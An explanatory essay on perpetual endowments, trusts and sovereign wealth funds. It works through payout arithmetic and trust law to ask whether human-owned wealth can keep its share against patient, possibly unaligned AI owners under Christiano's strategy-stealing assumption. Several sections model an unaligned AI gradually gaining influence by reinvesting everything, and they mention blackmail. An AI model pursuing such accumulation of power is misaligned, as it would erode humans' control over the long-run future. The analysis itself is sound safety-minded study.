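# Perpetual endowments, sovereign wealth funds and trusts as ways to keep human-owned wealth invested

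## What a perpetual fund is and why patience matters

A perpetual fund is a pool of invested wealth that its founder intends to last forever while paying something out each year. Universities, charities, mosques and governments have such funds. They spend some of what the investments earn and leave the capital invested.

Suppose a fund starts the year with 100 units of principal, the capital that should stay invested, and earns a real return of 4%, meaning 4% after inflation. At the end of the year it holds 104 units in start-of-year prices. It can pay out 4 and start the next year with 100, which buy as much as the original 100 did. If prices rose by 2% over the year, the account statement would show a gain of about 6%, and a manager who paid out all 6 would reduce the principal's purchasing power without noticing.

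The payout rate is the share of the fund's value that people spend in a year, in this case 4%. A spending rule is the formula or law that sets the payout, and small differences in the rule add up over decades. If the same fund starts with 100 units, earns 4% a year and pays out a flat 5 units a year, it runs out of money after about 41 years. If it instead pays out 5% of its value at the start of each year, it never runs out, because the payout shrinks along with the fund, but only about 60 units remain after fifty years. No real fund earns a steady 4%, so real spending rules also have to account for bad years. An owner who starts with 100 units and pays out nothing has 104 after one year and about 148 after ten. Any owner, human or AI, who reinvests nearly all returns is a patient accumulator.

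Somebody has to hold the 100 units, and the law has to stop that person from treating them as personal property. Common law does this through the trust. The *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), a guide by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) to the treaty on recognising trusts across borders, traces trusts to England around the twelfth century. Knights fighting abroad needed someone to manage property for them, as did orders of friars, whom canon law forbade to own any. At first, a beneficiary who disliked a trustee's decisions could only petition the monarch, and later the Lord Chancellor. Equity grew out of that practice. It is a body of principles that softens the common law and obliges the trustee to manage the property for the beneficiary's good.

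A trust is a legal relationship rather than an organization such as a company or a club. The founder (lawyers say "settlor") places assets under the control of a trustee, for a beneficiary or for a stated purpose. Under the treaty, the assets form a separate fund outside the trustee's own estate, although the title is in the name of the trustee or someone acting for the trustee. The trustee has the power and duty to manage the assets according to the founder's terms, and must account for doing so. Common-law countries keep the assets separate by splitting ownership in two. The trustee has the legal title and the beneficiary has an "equitable" interest, so a trustee who sells a house belonging to the trust must pass the proceeds to the beneficiary or use them as the terms direct. Countries in the civil-law tradition long held that a person has a single estate that cannot be divided in this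 way. HCCH explains that the treaty therefore requires only that the assets be separate. The option of naming a purpose matters a good deal for a fund with no end date, because a purpose can continue after any individual beneficiary has died.

Other arrangements serve a similar purpose. An endowment is wealth that donors give to an institution such as a university, which invests it and spends from the returns. A foundation is a separate legal entity that holds assets for a purpose, usually a charitable one. A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law, in which the founder sets aside property that can no longer be sold and dedicates its income to a stated purpose. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. Norway's oil fund is the best known.

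Sovereign wealth funds are the newest of these to operate at scale. The International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Santiago Principles*, a voluntary code from 2008, lists the usual sources of their money, including commodity exports, budget surpluses and the sale of state companies. It also calls for public rules on how governments withdraw and spend the money. Some of these funds exist to steady a government's budget through bad years, so not all are perpetual. In 2008 they held perhaps $2–3 trillion, between 1% and 2% of the world's financial assets of about $190 trillion. According to Das in *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, their assets now equal about 12% of a year's global output, up from 3–4% when the code was new. That figure compares the funds' assets with a year's production, so it does not measure their share of the world's wealth.

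### Why a majority might expect to keep its share

Most people who set up a perpetual fund have cared about what it pays for, such as scholars, hospitals and pensions, and rarely about its share of all wealth. The prospect of AI systems that own and invest wealth is a reason to care about that share too. Some of those systems might be unaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those of their human overseers. If wealth brings influence over the long-run future, the share people still hold in a century or a millennium could matter more than whether a fund's scholarships keep up with inflation.

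A reassuring argument that people who start far ahead will stay far ahead rests on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's model, players divide a prize of fixed size. Each player picks an action, and the division depends on all the actions and on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The rules are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proves that if a coalition has at least (k−1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, and knows how the other players choose their actions, it can secure at least (k−1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is.

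In the proof, the majority copies its rival. If k is 100, the majority has 99 players for every one on the other side. It divides itself into 99 groups, each the size of the rival. Each group then picks its actions at random with the same probabilities as the rival, independently of the other groups. All 100 groups, including the rival, now behave alike under rules that favour nobody, so each can expect 1% of the prize, and the majority can expect 99% in total. The majority doesn't need to know which actions are good, and its groups don't need to coordinate.

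The guarantee gives a large coalition only its proportional share, and a reader commenting on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds can get no more than half. Taylor worried about the copying. In the real world, the best way for a player to gain resources depends on that player's circumstances, so a plan to mine one's own hillside is useless to a neighbour with a swamp. The majority would have to copy the rival's general way of turning circumstances into resources, and Taylor did not see an obvious way to infer that from the rival's behaviour.

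### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would have to be true for Taylor's result to carry over to a world with unaligned AI. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. If this holds, humans can hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

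The influence has to be what Christiano calls "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to use it for. Unlike an AI with a fixed goal, people need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money in an investment account is about as flexible as influence gets. In Christiano's own example, an aligned AI does just what the unaligned one does, except that the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares someone who wants a happy universe with a machine that wants a universe of paperclips. The two can behave identically while they gather resources and differ only when they use them.

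Christiano defends the assumption by arguing that present actions hardly change which futures are physically possible. Leaving extinction aside, they mostly change how much weight different preferences carry, which depends largely on the resources of those who hold them. It seems that anyone can copy a strategy for gathering resources. Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers failed alignment the most important, because people who can build capable AI but can't direct it at their own goals can't use it to copy others' strategies. Another is blackmail, where a small group might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and a majority that wants the world to survive has no matching threat.

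Carlsmith adds a problem that would remain even if alignment were easy. Some agents might want only to grow and consume, like locusts. They could burn a galaxy's resources to set off slightly sooner for the next one, and nobody who wanted the galaxy for anything else would copy them. Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from. That seems generous given the length of the list. A perpetual fund can do little about blackmail, failed alignment or locusts, but it may help with the last of the eleven failures, which is about saving.

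### Spending a tenth on the future

Taylor's players want only their share of the prize, but people also want other things, such as food. Christiano's eleventh failure has the same starting point, with unaligned AI holding 1% of resources and humans holding 99%. The AI spends everything it has on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth. He writes that it wouldn't be surprising if the AI then ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

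The arithmetic assumes that influence divides in proportion to what each side puts in. The AI puts in 1 unit and humans put in a tenth of their 99, or 9.9, so the AI's share is 1 out of 10.9, a little over 9%, which Christiano rounds up. If humans put in half of what they have, the AI's share falls to about 2%. If they put in a hundredth, its share rises to about half, even though it started with only a hundredth of the resources. The AI doesn't have to be cleverer than its rivals or earn a better return in any of these cases.

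Christiano does not find this especially alarming. He calls it a one-time advantage, which is open to dispute, and notes that a majority could take it back, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai thought this too glib. In a comment on the post, he argued that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value, and that people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term far more weight. In that case, an AI that faithfully served their present wishes would be helping them make a mistake. Christiano answered that he also worried about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to mess it up.

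Patience has this effect among human investors too. In an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano observed that more patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth, and he expected the most influential people a thousand years from now to descend, at least in their values, from those who care today about what happens then. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a related contest, in which a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will later command. Every household saves more to enlarge its share of that labour, and because they all do it, the gains cancel out. But if one owner saves and the rest do not, that owner keeps the gain, as the unaligned AI does in Christiano's example.

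A perpetual fund may offer an answer. The humans in the example lose ground because they would rather spend now, and without some constraint they will face the same temptation next year. A founder can settle the matter once by putting the principal off limits and letting people live on part of the return. The fund at the start of this section had 104 units at the end of its year, paid out 4 and kept about 96% of its wealth invested. That figure is not quite comparable to Christiano's tenth, which is a permanent fraction of everything people have. The 96% covers only one year, and a perpetual fund has to last for many.

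Keeping the money invested does not guarantee that it will keep serving the people it was meant for. Christiano points out in his earlier essay that a foundation can only continue by hiring, and that each round of new staff pulls its values back towards those of the people available to hire. A founder can resist this by fixing the fund's purpose permanently, but then nobody can later change how the wealth and the influence it brings are used. An AI manager might follow its instructions more faithfully than a succession of employees would, provided it is aligned.

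The case for perpetual funds depends on whether people who live on part of the return, with AI managing the investments, can keep their share of the world's wealth when other owners reinvest nearly everything. People can check this, at least in part, against existing funds and with some fairly simple arithmetic.

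## Deciding what to preserve: purchasing power or share of all wealth

Founders usually want a fund to preserve its principal, which can mean at least three things. The principal might keep its purchasing power, its size relative to the economy, or its size relative to the wealth of another owner who started with the same amount and never spends any of it. A fund can do well by one of these standards and very badly by another, and each allows a different payout.

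### How much people can spend under each standard

Let r be the fund's real return and g the economy's yearly growth after inflation. Suppose that at the end of each year, trustees pay out a share p of what the fund held at the start of that year. A fund that starts with 100 units then earns 100r, pays out 100p, and grows at a rate of r − p. The highest payout depends on whether the fund has to keep up with prices or with total wealth.

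A fund keeps its purchasing power if people spend no more than its real return, r. If it earns 5% after inflation, they can spend 5%, which is roughly what the economist James Tobin meant by the income of a university endowment.

To keep pace with the economy, the fund has to grow at the economy's growth rate, g, which leaves r − g to spend, where r is the fund's return. If the return is 5% and the economy grows by 1%, the fund can spend 4% of its capital. Piketty (2016), in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, states the same rule as a share of income. A family that wants its capital to grow with the economy must reinvest a fraction g/r of its capital income and can consume the rest. With the same figures, it reinvests 20% of that income and consumes 80%, which is again 4% of the capital. Faster growth leaves less to spend. If the economy grew by 3%, the fund could pay out only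 2%, and if growth exceeded the return, the fund would fall behind even if it paid out nothing.

If an owner reinvests everything, their wealth grows at the rate of return, r. A fund earning the same return can keep up with that owner only if it pays out nothing, however high r is.

Few human owners have ever reinvested everything for long. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that in practice capitalists face risk, divide their fortunes among descendants and consume at least part of their wealth. A perpetual fund has no heirs and has a rule limiting consumption, so it already comes closer to reinvesting everything than most families do. An AI owner might go further and consume nothing.

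A founder who cares about long-run influence will probably look at the fund's share of all wealth. Even if the fund keeps pace with the economy, that share changes when total wealth grows at a different rate. Piketty finds that wealth has recently grown faster than income, partly because of real estate prices. He also cites rankings such as the Forbes list, which suggest that the largest fortunes have grown by 6–7% a year in real terms, while average wealth has grown by 1–2%. A fund growing at 1.5% a year would keep its share of the total, but its size relative to a fortune growing at 6.5% would fall to about 9% of its starting level in fifty years. The names on such lists change, so few actual fortunes have grown that fast for that long.

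If all owners earn the same return r and nobody saves out of wages, total wealth grows at r minus the wealth-weighted average payout rate. A fund therefore keeps its share as long as it pays out no more than that average. Suppose ordinary owners spend 3% of their wealth a year and patient accumulators spend nothing. While the accumulators own very little of the total, a fund can spend almost 3% and keep its share. Once they own half of all wealth, the average is 1.5%, and a fund that still spends 3% loses share every year. The payout that preserves a fund's share falls towards zero as the accumulators' share approaches 100%.

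### A fund that stands still

A fund that starts with 100 units, earns 3% a year and pays out 3% meets the purchasing-power standard, because its principal stays at 100 forever.

A second fund also starts with 100 units and earns 3%, but pays out nothing. After ten years it holds about 134 units. After 24 years it holds a little over 200, so the first fund is about half its size. After a century the second fund holds about 1,922 units and the first is about 5% of its size. After two centuries the first is about 0.3% of its size.

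A higher return barely changes the first fund's relative size. Suppose both funds earn 10% a year and the first still pays out 3% of its value. After 100 years the first fund has grown 868-fold and the second almost 13,800-fold, so the first is about 6% of the second's size, only slightly larger than before. If r is the return and p is the payout rate, the first fund's relative size is multiplied each year by (1 + r − p)/(1 + r). When p is small, this is close to 1 − p, whatever the return. Paying out 3% of the fund therefore reduces its relative size by roughly 3% every year.

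### Spending a fixed sum instead

The result is very different if people spend a fixed sum. Let W be the initial wealth and c the annual spending in constant prices. Suppose the founder divides the fund in two at the start. One part, c/r, earns exactly c a year, so it can cover the spending for ever without growing or shrinking. Nobody spends from the other part, W − c/r, so it grows at the full rate r.

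After t years the whole fund is worth (W − c/r)(1 + r)^t + c/r. An owner who began with W and reinvested everything has W(1 + r)^t. Dividing the first by the second gives the fund's relative size:

1 − c/(rW) + [c/(rW)] / (1 + r)^t

The last term shrinks towards zero, so the relative size settles at 1 − c/(rW). If people spend 3 units a year from an initial 100 and the return is 10%, the returns on 30 units cover the spending and the other 70 can grow, so the fund settles at 70% of the size of one that reinvests everything. At a return of 5%, covering the same spending takes 60 units, and the fund settles at 40%. At 3% it takes all 100, so the fund doesn't grow. At 2% it would take 150 units, more than the fund starts with, and the money runs out after about 55 years.

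The table shows the size of a fund that starts with 100 units and pays out 3 in its first year, as a percentage of an otherwise identical fund that pays out nothing.

| Real return | Fixed sum, after 100 years | Fixed sum, eventually | Fixed 3%, after 100 years | Fixed 3%, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 40.5% | 40% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 70.0% | 70% | 6.3% | 0% |

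Governments that live off oil or minerals use a similar calculation. *How to Design a Fiscal Strategy in a Resource-Rich Country* (Basdevant, Hooley and Imamoglu 2021), a guide from the International Monetary Fund, treats such a government's finances as sustainable if its net assets W, including the resources still in the ground, cover the present value of its future deficits, calculated without resource revenue or interest. Present value is the amount needed today, invested at the going return r, to pay for all of those deficits. For a constant sum c paid for ever, the present value is c/r, so the test is whether c/r is no more than W. A government can just pass this test and still see its fund shrink to almost nothing relative to the wealth of an owner who reinvests. To keep a lasting relative size, it has to pass with room to spare.

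In a growing economy, people may want the payout to grow too. If the yearly payout starts at c and rises at a rate h that is lower than r, its present value is c/(r − h), and the fund's size relative to the full reinvestor's settles at 1 − c/[(r − h)W]. Suppose the return is 5% and the first payout is 3 units from a fund of 100. If the payout then rises by 1% a year, the fund settles at 25% of the full reinvestor's size, compared with 40% if the payout stays constant. If the payout rises by 2% a year, the fund also grows by 2%, so the payout is always exactly 3% of the fund, and the fund's relative size falls towards zero. Paying out a fixed percentage therefore makes spending grow just fast enough that the relative size never settles above zero. With a return of 10%, a payout that starts at 3 units and rises by 2% a year still leaves the fund at about 62% of the full reinvestor's size.

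Trustees would find a fixed sum hard to defend. At a return of 5%, a fund that started with 100 units and paid out 3 a year would hold about 5,300 after a century, and the payout would be less than a thousandth of its value. If the economy grew by 2% a year, the economy would be seven times larger by then, and a payout that once seemed generous would look stingy. If the trustees reset the sum every 25 years to 3% of the fund's current value, the fund after 100 years would be about 11% of the size of one that reinvested everything, compared with 40% if they never reset it. Resetting it every year is the same as paying a fixed percentage, and the figure falls to 5.5%.

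### Is the cost of impatience paid only once?

This distinction helps with the disagreement between Christiano and Wei Dai over whether impatience gives an unaligned AI only a "one-time advantage". Christiano argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that we can consider only people's preferences about the long-term future. Someone who cares less about that future has less weight in the mix of long-term preferences, and the contest then proceeds as before.

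In terms of money, this describes the fixed-sum pattern, in which people set aside enough to pay for everything they will ever consume and invest the rest as patiently as the AI does. Christiano's example, in which humans devote a tenth of their resources to the future, matches a fixed payout of 4.5 units a year from every 100 when the return is 5%, because 90 units cover the payout and 10 are free to grow. An AI that starts with 1% of all wealth ends up with about 9%, and its share then stops growing. Christiano is right about this pattern, and about any plan whose total cost in present value is less than people's starting wealth.

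He is wrong if people spend a fixed percentage. Give the AI 1% of all wealth and humans 99%, let both earn 5%, and let humans spend 3% of what they own each year. The AI's share reaches about 15% after a century, passes half after roughly 160 years and is 77% after two centuries. Had humans kept to the sum they spent in the first year, the AI's share would have levelled off at about 2.5%. (Both calculations assume that owners earn equal returns and never suffer a disaster.)

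Wei Dai replied that he was not sure the loss would happen only once. In another comment he suggested, without working it out, that Christiano's claim may be false if people's values are not consistent over time, so that they later reject plans they make today. This could happen with the trustees who keep resetting the payout. Each time, they honestly intend to spend a modest fixed sum, but a larger fund makes a larger sum look modest. A founder who wants the loss from impatience to happen only once has to use the fund's legal terms to stop later trustees from resetting the payout.

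Wei Dai also objects that even a single loss could be very harmful if long-term preferences are the right ones. This objection holds under either spending pattern, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how much wealth each side has at the start. With a fixed payout of 3 units from every 100 and a return of 5%, an AI that begins with 1% of wealth ends with 2.5%, leaving humans with nearly everything. If it begins with half, it ends with 71%. Christiano's reassurance therefore holds only if the loss is small as well as final, and he argues mainly that it is final.

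Christiano also suggested that a majority could regain its lost share of wealth by taxing savers. Piketty estimates that if the largest fortunes grow at 6–7% a year while average wealth grows at 1–2%, holding wealth concentration steady might take a yearly tax of 5% or more on the top fortunes. In the example where humans spend 3% of their wealth, the tax on the AI would have to be about 3% of its wealth a year, or somewhat less if the proceeds went into human funds. It would have to continue for as long as humans kept spending at that rate. A majority could presumably impose the tax early on, but might lack the power to do so once the AI owned most of the wealth.

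These figures measure wealth, but spending can also buy influence. Piketty notes that very rich people spend most of their resources on influence, prestige and power, and asks whether the money that the Koch brothers, two American industrialists, put into political campaigns should count as consumption. A fund that pays for research or lobbying may shape the future more than it would by reinvesting the same money. Christiano's comparison allows for this because it counts everything the AI spends on influencing the future. The arithmetic for funds treats every payout as lost, so it overstates the loss of influence to the extent that payouts buy influence.

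### Why the most patient owner may end up with everything

Economists have studied the same contest among households for almost a century. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey considered families that live forever and differ only in how much they discount the future. He conjectured that society would split into two classes, with the thrifty living well and everyone else reduced to subsistence. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this, in which the most patient household eventually owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

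The process depends on how saving affects returns. Suppose three households discount the future at 2%, 3% and 5% a year, and capital earns 4%. The first two save, because the return more than makes up for the wait, while the third spends its capital. As the savers build more factories and machines, each additional one earns less, so the return falls. Once it drops below 3%, the second household also begins to spend its capital, but the first keeps saving. The return eventually settles at 2%, by which time the first household owns everything. A much smaller difference in patience would produce the same result more slowly.

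The proof assumes that each household discounts future satisfaction at a constant rate and adds it up year by year. It also assumes that all households earn the same return, that none can borrow against future wages, and that households live forever, or at least pass their patience on to their heirs unchanged.

In a growing economy, a household can keep its share of wealth without reinvesting all its returns. Piketty gives the standard formula for the long-run return, r = θ + γg, where θ is the household's discount rate, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the household grows richer, and g is the economy's growth rate. If θ is 3%, γ is 2 and g is 1%, capital earns 5%, and the household can consume 4% of its capital each year while the rest grows as fast as the economy. An AI owner with the same γ that doesn't discount the future at all would keep saving until the return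 fell to 2%. A household that needs 5% to make saving worthwhile would start running down its capital long before then.

A perpetual fund could survive in that economy because its payout depends on its spending rule rather than on anyone's impatience. With a return of 2% and growth of 1%, it can pay out 1% a year and hold its share. A fund with a fixed 3% payout would shrink by 1% a year. A rule that sets the payout at r − g, and so lowers it as returns fall, is therefore much safer than one that fixes a percentage while returns are high. A fund would find it harder to hold its share alongside an AI that never consumed anything, because the AI's saving would keep pushing the return down towards the growth rate until the fund could pay out nothing without losing share. Falling returns would also raise the cost of funding a fixed sum, so the floors of 40% and 70% hold only if returns stay where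 they started.

Real economies have not ended up with a single owner, but patience does seem to matter. *Cross-country variation in patience* uses large international surveys and finds that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting surpluses with the rest of the world and so build up foreign assets. This fits the direction of Becker's result but doesn't show that one country would eventually own everything.

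In the models Piketty describes, some families split their wealth among many children, some make bad investments, and some like to spend. These shocks keep wealth inequality from growing without limit, but the level at which it settles depends strongly on r − g, the gap between the return on wealth and the economy's growth rate. In one simulation, raising the gap from 2% to 3% increases the share of wealth owned by the richest 1% from perhaps 20–30% to 50–60%.

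Population growth can also prevent the most patient people from ending up with all the capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models newcomers who arrive with no wealth and whom existing households ignore when they plan. In some cases the most patient end up with all the capital, while in others less patient people keep some. Public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. A government may therefore be able to keep wealth in the hands of less patient people without directly taxing the most patient.

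Death may be the most important of these obstacles. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) modelled an economy in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but they never own everything, because a patient person's fortune eventually passes to someone who would rather spend it. An AI owner that kept the same goals indefinitely would have no such heirs. A perpetual fund has successive trustees instead, and the founder's terms and the law that enforces them determine whether those trustees can spend the principal.

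## Choosing a legal form that is allowed to last

To stop later trustees from resetting the payout, a founder has to write terms that bind people who are not yet born. English and American courts have long limited how far ahead anyone can do this, mainly through the rule against perpetuities, which restricts how long a founder can leave the future ownership of property unsettled. A second, less famous rule restricts how long a trust can keep reinvesting its income. Legislatures have relaxed both rules unevenly and treat charities differently from families, so whether a patient fund is possible can depend on its legal form.

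### How the rule against perpetuities works

Under the rule, an interest in property is void unless it is certain from the start to vest or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive at its creation. An interest vests once its owner is known and has no condition left to meet, even if the owner must still wait for the property. If a will leaves a house to a widow for life and then to her son Tom, Tom's interest vests immediately, although he can't move in until she dies. If the will gives Tom the house only if he qualifies as a doctor, his interest is "contingent" until he does. That gift is also valid, because Tom is already alive and we will know whether he qualified by the time he dies.

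The difficulty comes with people who don't exist yet, and law teachers usually explain it with a pair of gifts. Suppose a woman dies with two living children and no grandchildren yet, and her will leaves a fund to those of her grandchildren who reach 21. She can't have more children, so every grandchild will have a parent who was alive when she died. Each grandchild will be born before that parent dies, or within a few months afterwards, which the rule allows for. The gift is therefore valid, because all the grandchildren will have reached 21, or died younger, within 21 years of the death of her last surviving child.

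Now suppose the will says 25. The last surviving child might have a baby and die a year later. The baby would reach 25 about 24 years after that death, three years too late. Other living people don't help, since nobody can be sure in advance that any particular one of them will live long enough. At common law, the mere possibility of this makes the gift void for all the grandchildren, even those who would have qualified in time, because each grandchild's share depends on how many others qualify.

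Courts applied this test even to very unlikely possibilities. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) gives the example of a fund left to a man for life, then to his widow, then to his surviving descendants. Even if the man is happily married, he could later marry someone born after the will took effect. She might outlive everyone who was alive when it took effect by more than 21 years, so the gift to the descendants is void. From the 1950s some American states told their courts to wait and see what actually happened, and a model statute of 1986 allowed 90 years for this.

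Good lawyers had already learned to make a trust last most of a century under the old rule. They could name a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families and have the trust run until 21 years after the last of them died. English lawyers used the living descendants of a monarch. But no drafting could make a family trust perpetual, because nobody can be certain at the start who its beneficiaries will be in three hundred years.

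The rule goes back to the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682. An earl whose eldest son was mentally incapable had settled a barony on his second son, Henry. If the eldest died childless and Henry inherited the main title, the barony was to go to a younger brother, Charles. Both things happened, but Henry refused to hand over the barony. The Lord Chancellor found for Charles because the uncertainty was bound to end within the lifetime of a brother already born. Later judges added the 21 years, which gave the next generation time to grow up.

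*And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) compares today's perpetual trusts with two earlier ways landowners tried to keep property in the family. The fee tail passed land down a line of descendants, until lawyers found that the current holder could break it with a staged lawsuit called a common recovery. The strict settlement gave the father the land for life and his eldest son the right to it afterwards. Families usually persuaded the son to sign a new settlement when he came of age, so keeping land this way for many generations depended on each heir's consent at least as much as on the wording of the original document.

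Charities are exempt from the rule against perpetuities, so a fund for a hospital or a university can last forever. The exemption covers only how long charities can hold the money, so a gift can still fail if it would reach its first charity only after some remote event, such as the death of the founder's last descendant.

### The limit on reinvesting income

For a patient fund, the rule against accumulations matters more, because it restricts reinvestment itself. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) traces the rule to Peter Thellusson, a very rich merchant who died in 1797. His will told the trustees to reinvest all the income from the bulk of his estate for as long as any of nine male descendants lived, and then to give the total to the oldest male descendant. One estimate was that £600,000 would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million.

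The family went to court and lost. In *Thellusson v Woodford* (1805), the House of Lords held that a founder may order income to accumulate for as long as the rule against perpetuities lets ownership stay unsettled. Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which restricted future founders to much shorter periods, such as the rest of the founder's life, 21 years after the founder's death, or the childhood of certain beneficiaries.

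Thellusson's trust never grew as large as the public had feared. It ended in 1856 with less than £1 million, having grown by under 0.9% a year. Sitkoff blames fees, court supervision and a legal bias towards bonds and mortgages. Benjamin Franklin's two charitable trusts, of £1,000 each, also had disappointing results. After two centuries the Boston trust had less than $5 million and the Philadelphia trust less than half that, although both had spent most of their principal after the first century, as Franklin had directed.

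A trust that reinvests everything gains on owners who spend some of their returns, even if it earns no more than they do. Sitkoff, following the law professor Jonathan Macey, overlooks this when he draws the broader conclusion that accumulation can't concentrate wealth unless trustees consistently beat every other investor, which they don't. Thellusson's and Franklin's trusts are good evidence that accumulation plans tend to go wrong in practice, but not that a well-run one would be harmless.

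American courts mostly kept the longer limit that the House of Lords had approved. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Gertman v. Burdick* (1941) that income could accumulate for the whole perpetuities period. Sitkoff argues that this period is now infinite in states that have abolished the rule against perpetuities, so income can accumulate there forever. Delaware, Illinois and South Dakota removed the doubt by statute.

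A case from Maine shows what can go wrong where a legislature has not done so. In *White v. Fleet Bank of Maine* (1999), a handwritten will set up a trust to last as long as the law would permit. The founder's descendants were to receive three quarters of the income, and the trustee was to reinvest the remaining quarter every year. Many perpetual funds need a similar spending rule. The court upheld the trust but struck down the reinvestment clause because it had no time limit. It gave the property covered by that clause to the founder's heirs.

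Founders have two ways to reduce this risk. They can let the trustee choose whether to reinvest, as most professionally drafted perpetual trusts do. But living beneficiaries can then press for more money and ask a court to decide whether the trustee has abused that discretion, which makes the fund more likely to pay out sooner. Founders can also rely on growth that the law doesn't count as income. Trust accounting traditionally treats dividends, interest and rent as income, and a rise in the price of shares as part of the principal. A trust that pays out all its income can therefore still grow if it owns companies that reinvest their profits.

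In the United States, charitable trusts are exempt from both the perpetuities rule and the accumulations rule, although tax law makes private foundations pay out a minimum each year. In England, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, which took effect in April 2010, gives new private trusts a fixed life of 125 years and lets them accumulate income throughout. English charitable trusts can last forever but can generally accumulate income for only 21 years, or for the founder's lifetime. An English founder who wants a century of reinvestment may therefore do better with a family trust than a charitable one.

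### How American states undid the rule

Much of the United States abolished or weakened the rule against perpetuities because of a tax reform. Before 1986, a rich woman could leave a fund in trust for her daughter, then her granddaughter, then her great-grandchildren. The government might tax the original gift, but it collected nothing when the daughter or granddaughter died, because each had only a right to benefit from the fund for life and had nothing to pass on. Congress responded that year with the generation-skipping transfer tax, which applies when wealth in trust passes to grandchildren or more distant descendants.

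Congress exempted the first $1 million that each giver put into such trusts, along with all later growth, for as long as the trust lasts. It left that length of time to state law, so a state that abolished its perpetuities rule could offer families a permanent exemption from the tax. Lawyers call these arrangements dynasty trusts. At today's rate of 40%, a fund taxed once a generation keeps 60% each time, so after four generations it has about 13% of what an exempt fund with the same returns and payouts would have.

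Bankers and trust lawyers lobbied their legislatures to abolish the rule against perpetuities. Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota already allowed perpetual trusts before the generation-skipping transfer tax, and Delaware followed in 1995. In *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, Dukeminier and Krier (2003) counted at least seventeen jurisdictions that had abolished the rule for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. They called the tax the "prime mover" and worried that legislatures had hardly considered whether the rule was worth keeping for its own sake.

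States have continued to lengthen the period a trust may last. Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, a law firm's guide, explains that Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 for trusts created from August 2025. It says over 30 other states have also lengthened their periods. Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law*, from another firm, likewise says most states permit long-lasting trusts. Texas allows 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), and South Dakota has no limit. A limit of 300 or 500 years hardly constrains a founder in practice, but a fund meant for the very long run would eventually reach it.

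### How much people want a perpetual trust

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach tried to measure how much money followed these changes. Banks and trust companies under federal supervision report their personal trust holdings each year. They collected the state totals from 1985 to 2003, a period in which seventeen states abolished the rule. They then compared the change in trust assets in states that abolished the rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it, which removes the effect of the stock market and of lasting differences between states.

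On average, abolition added about $6 billion to a state's trust assets, at a time when the average state had about $19 billion. Across seventeen states, that comes to roughly $100 billion, or a tenth of trust assets reported in 2003. The estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion. The average gain falls to about $4 billion if the analysis allows each state its own underlying trend. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the money was new, or how much went into trusts that really were perpetual.

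They learned more about people's motives by comparing state income taxes. States that abolished the rule and did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts gained about $14 billion each, while those that abolished it but taxed that income had no visible gain. People seeking tax savings would behave this way, but people who wanted lasting control for its own sake would presumably have avoided the tax too.

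To separate the two motives, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff looked at the years before the federal tax existed in *Perpetuities or Tax* (2005). If founders wanted perpetual control for its own sake, Idaho and Wisconsin should have attracted unusual amounts of trust money, as should South Dakota after it abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983. They examined 797 yearly state totals from 1969 to 1984, allowing for population and income, and found no sign of this.

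This is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Idaho and Wisconsin had abolished their rules before the data began, and both taxed trust income, which could have kept founders away. South Dakota did not tax it, but had only a few years without the rule before Congress acted. Its trust business grew rapidly in the 1990s, after lawyers understood the tax advantage and Delaware abolished its rule too.

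Scotland offers some support from outside the United States. It has never had a rule against perpetuities, yet Scottish lawyers could name only a handful of private perpetual trusts when the English Law Commission asked about them in the 1990s. Few trusts there lasted more than about a hundred years. One from the eighteenth century had become impossible to run because nobody could be sure who its beneficiaries were.

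The legal scholar Joshua Tate studied the websites of estate planners. Besides saving tax, the planners promised to protect a family's money from its heirs' bad judgment. The websites are advertisements, so they show what the planners thought would sell, but planners probably have some idea of what their clients want.

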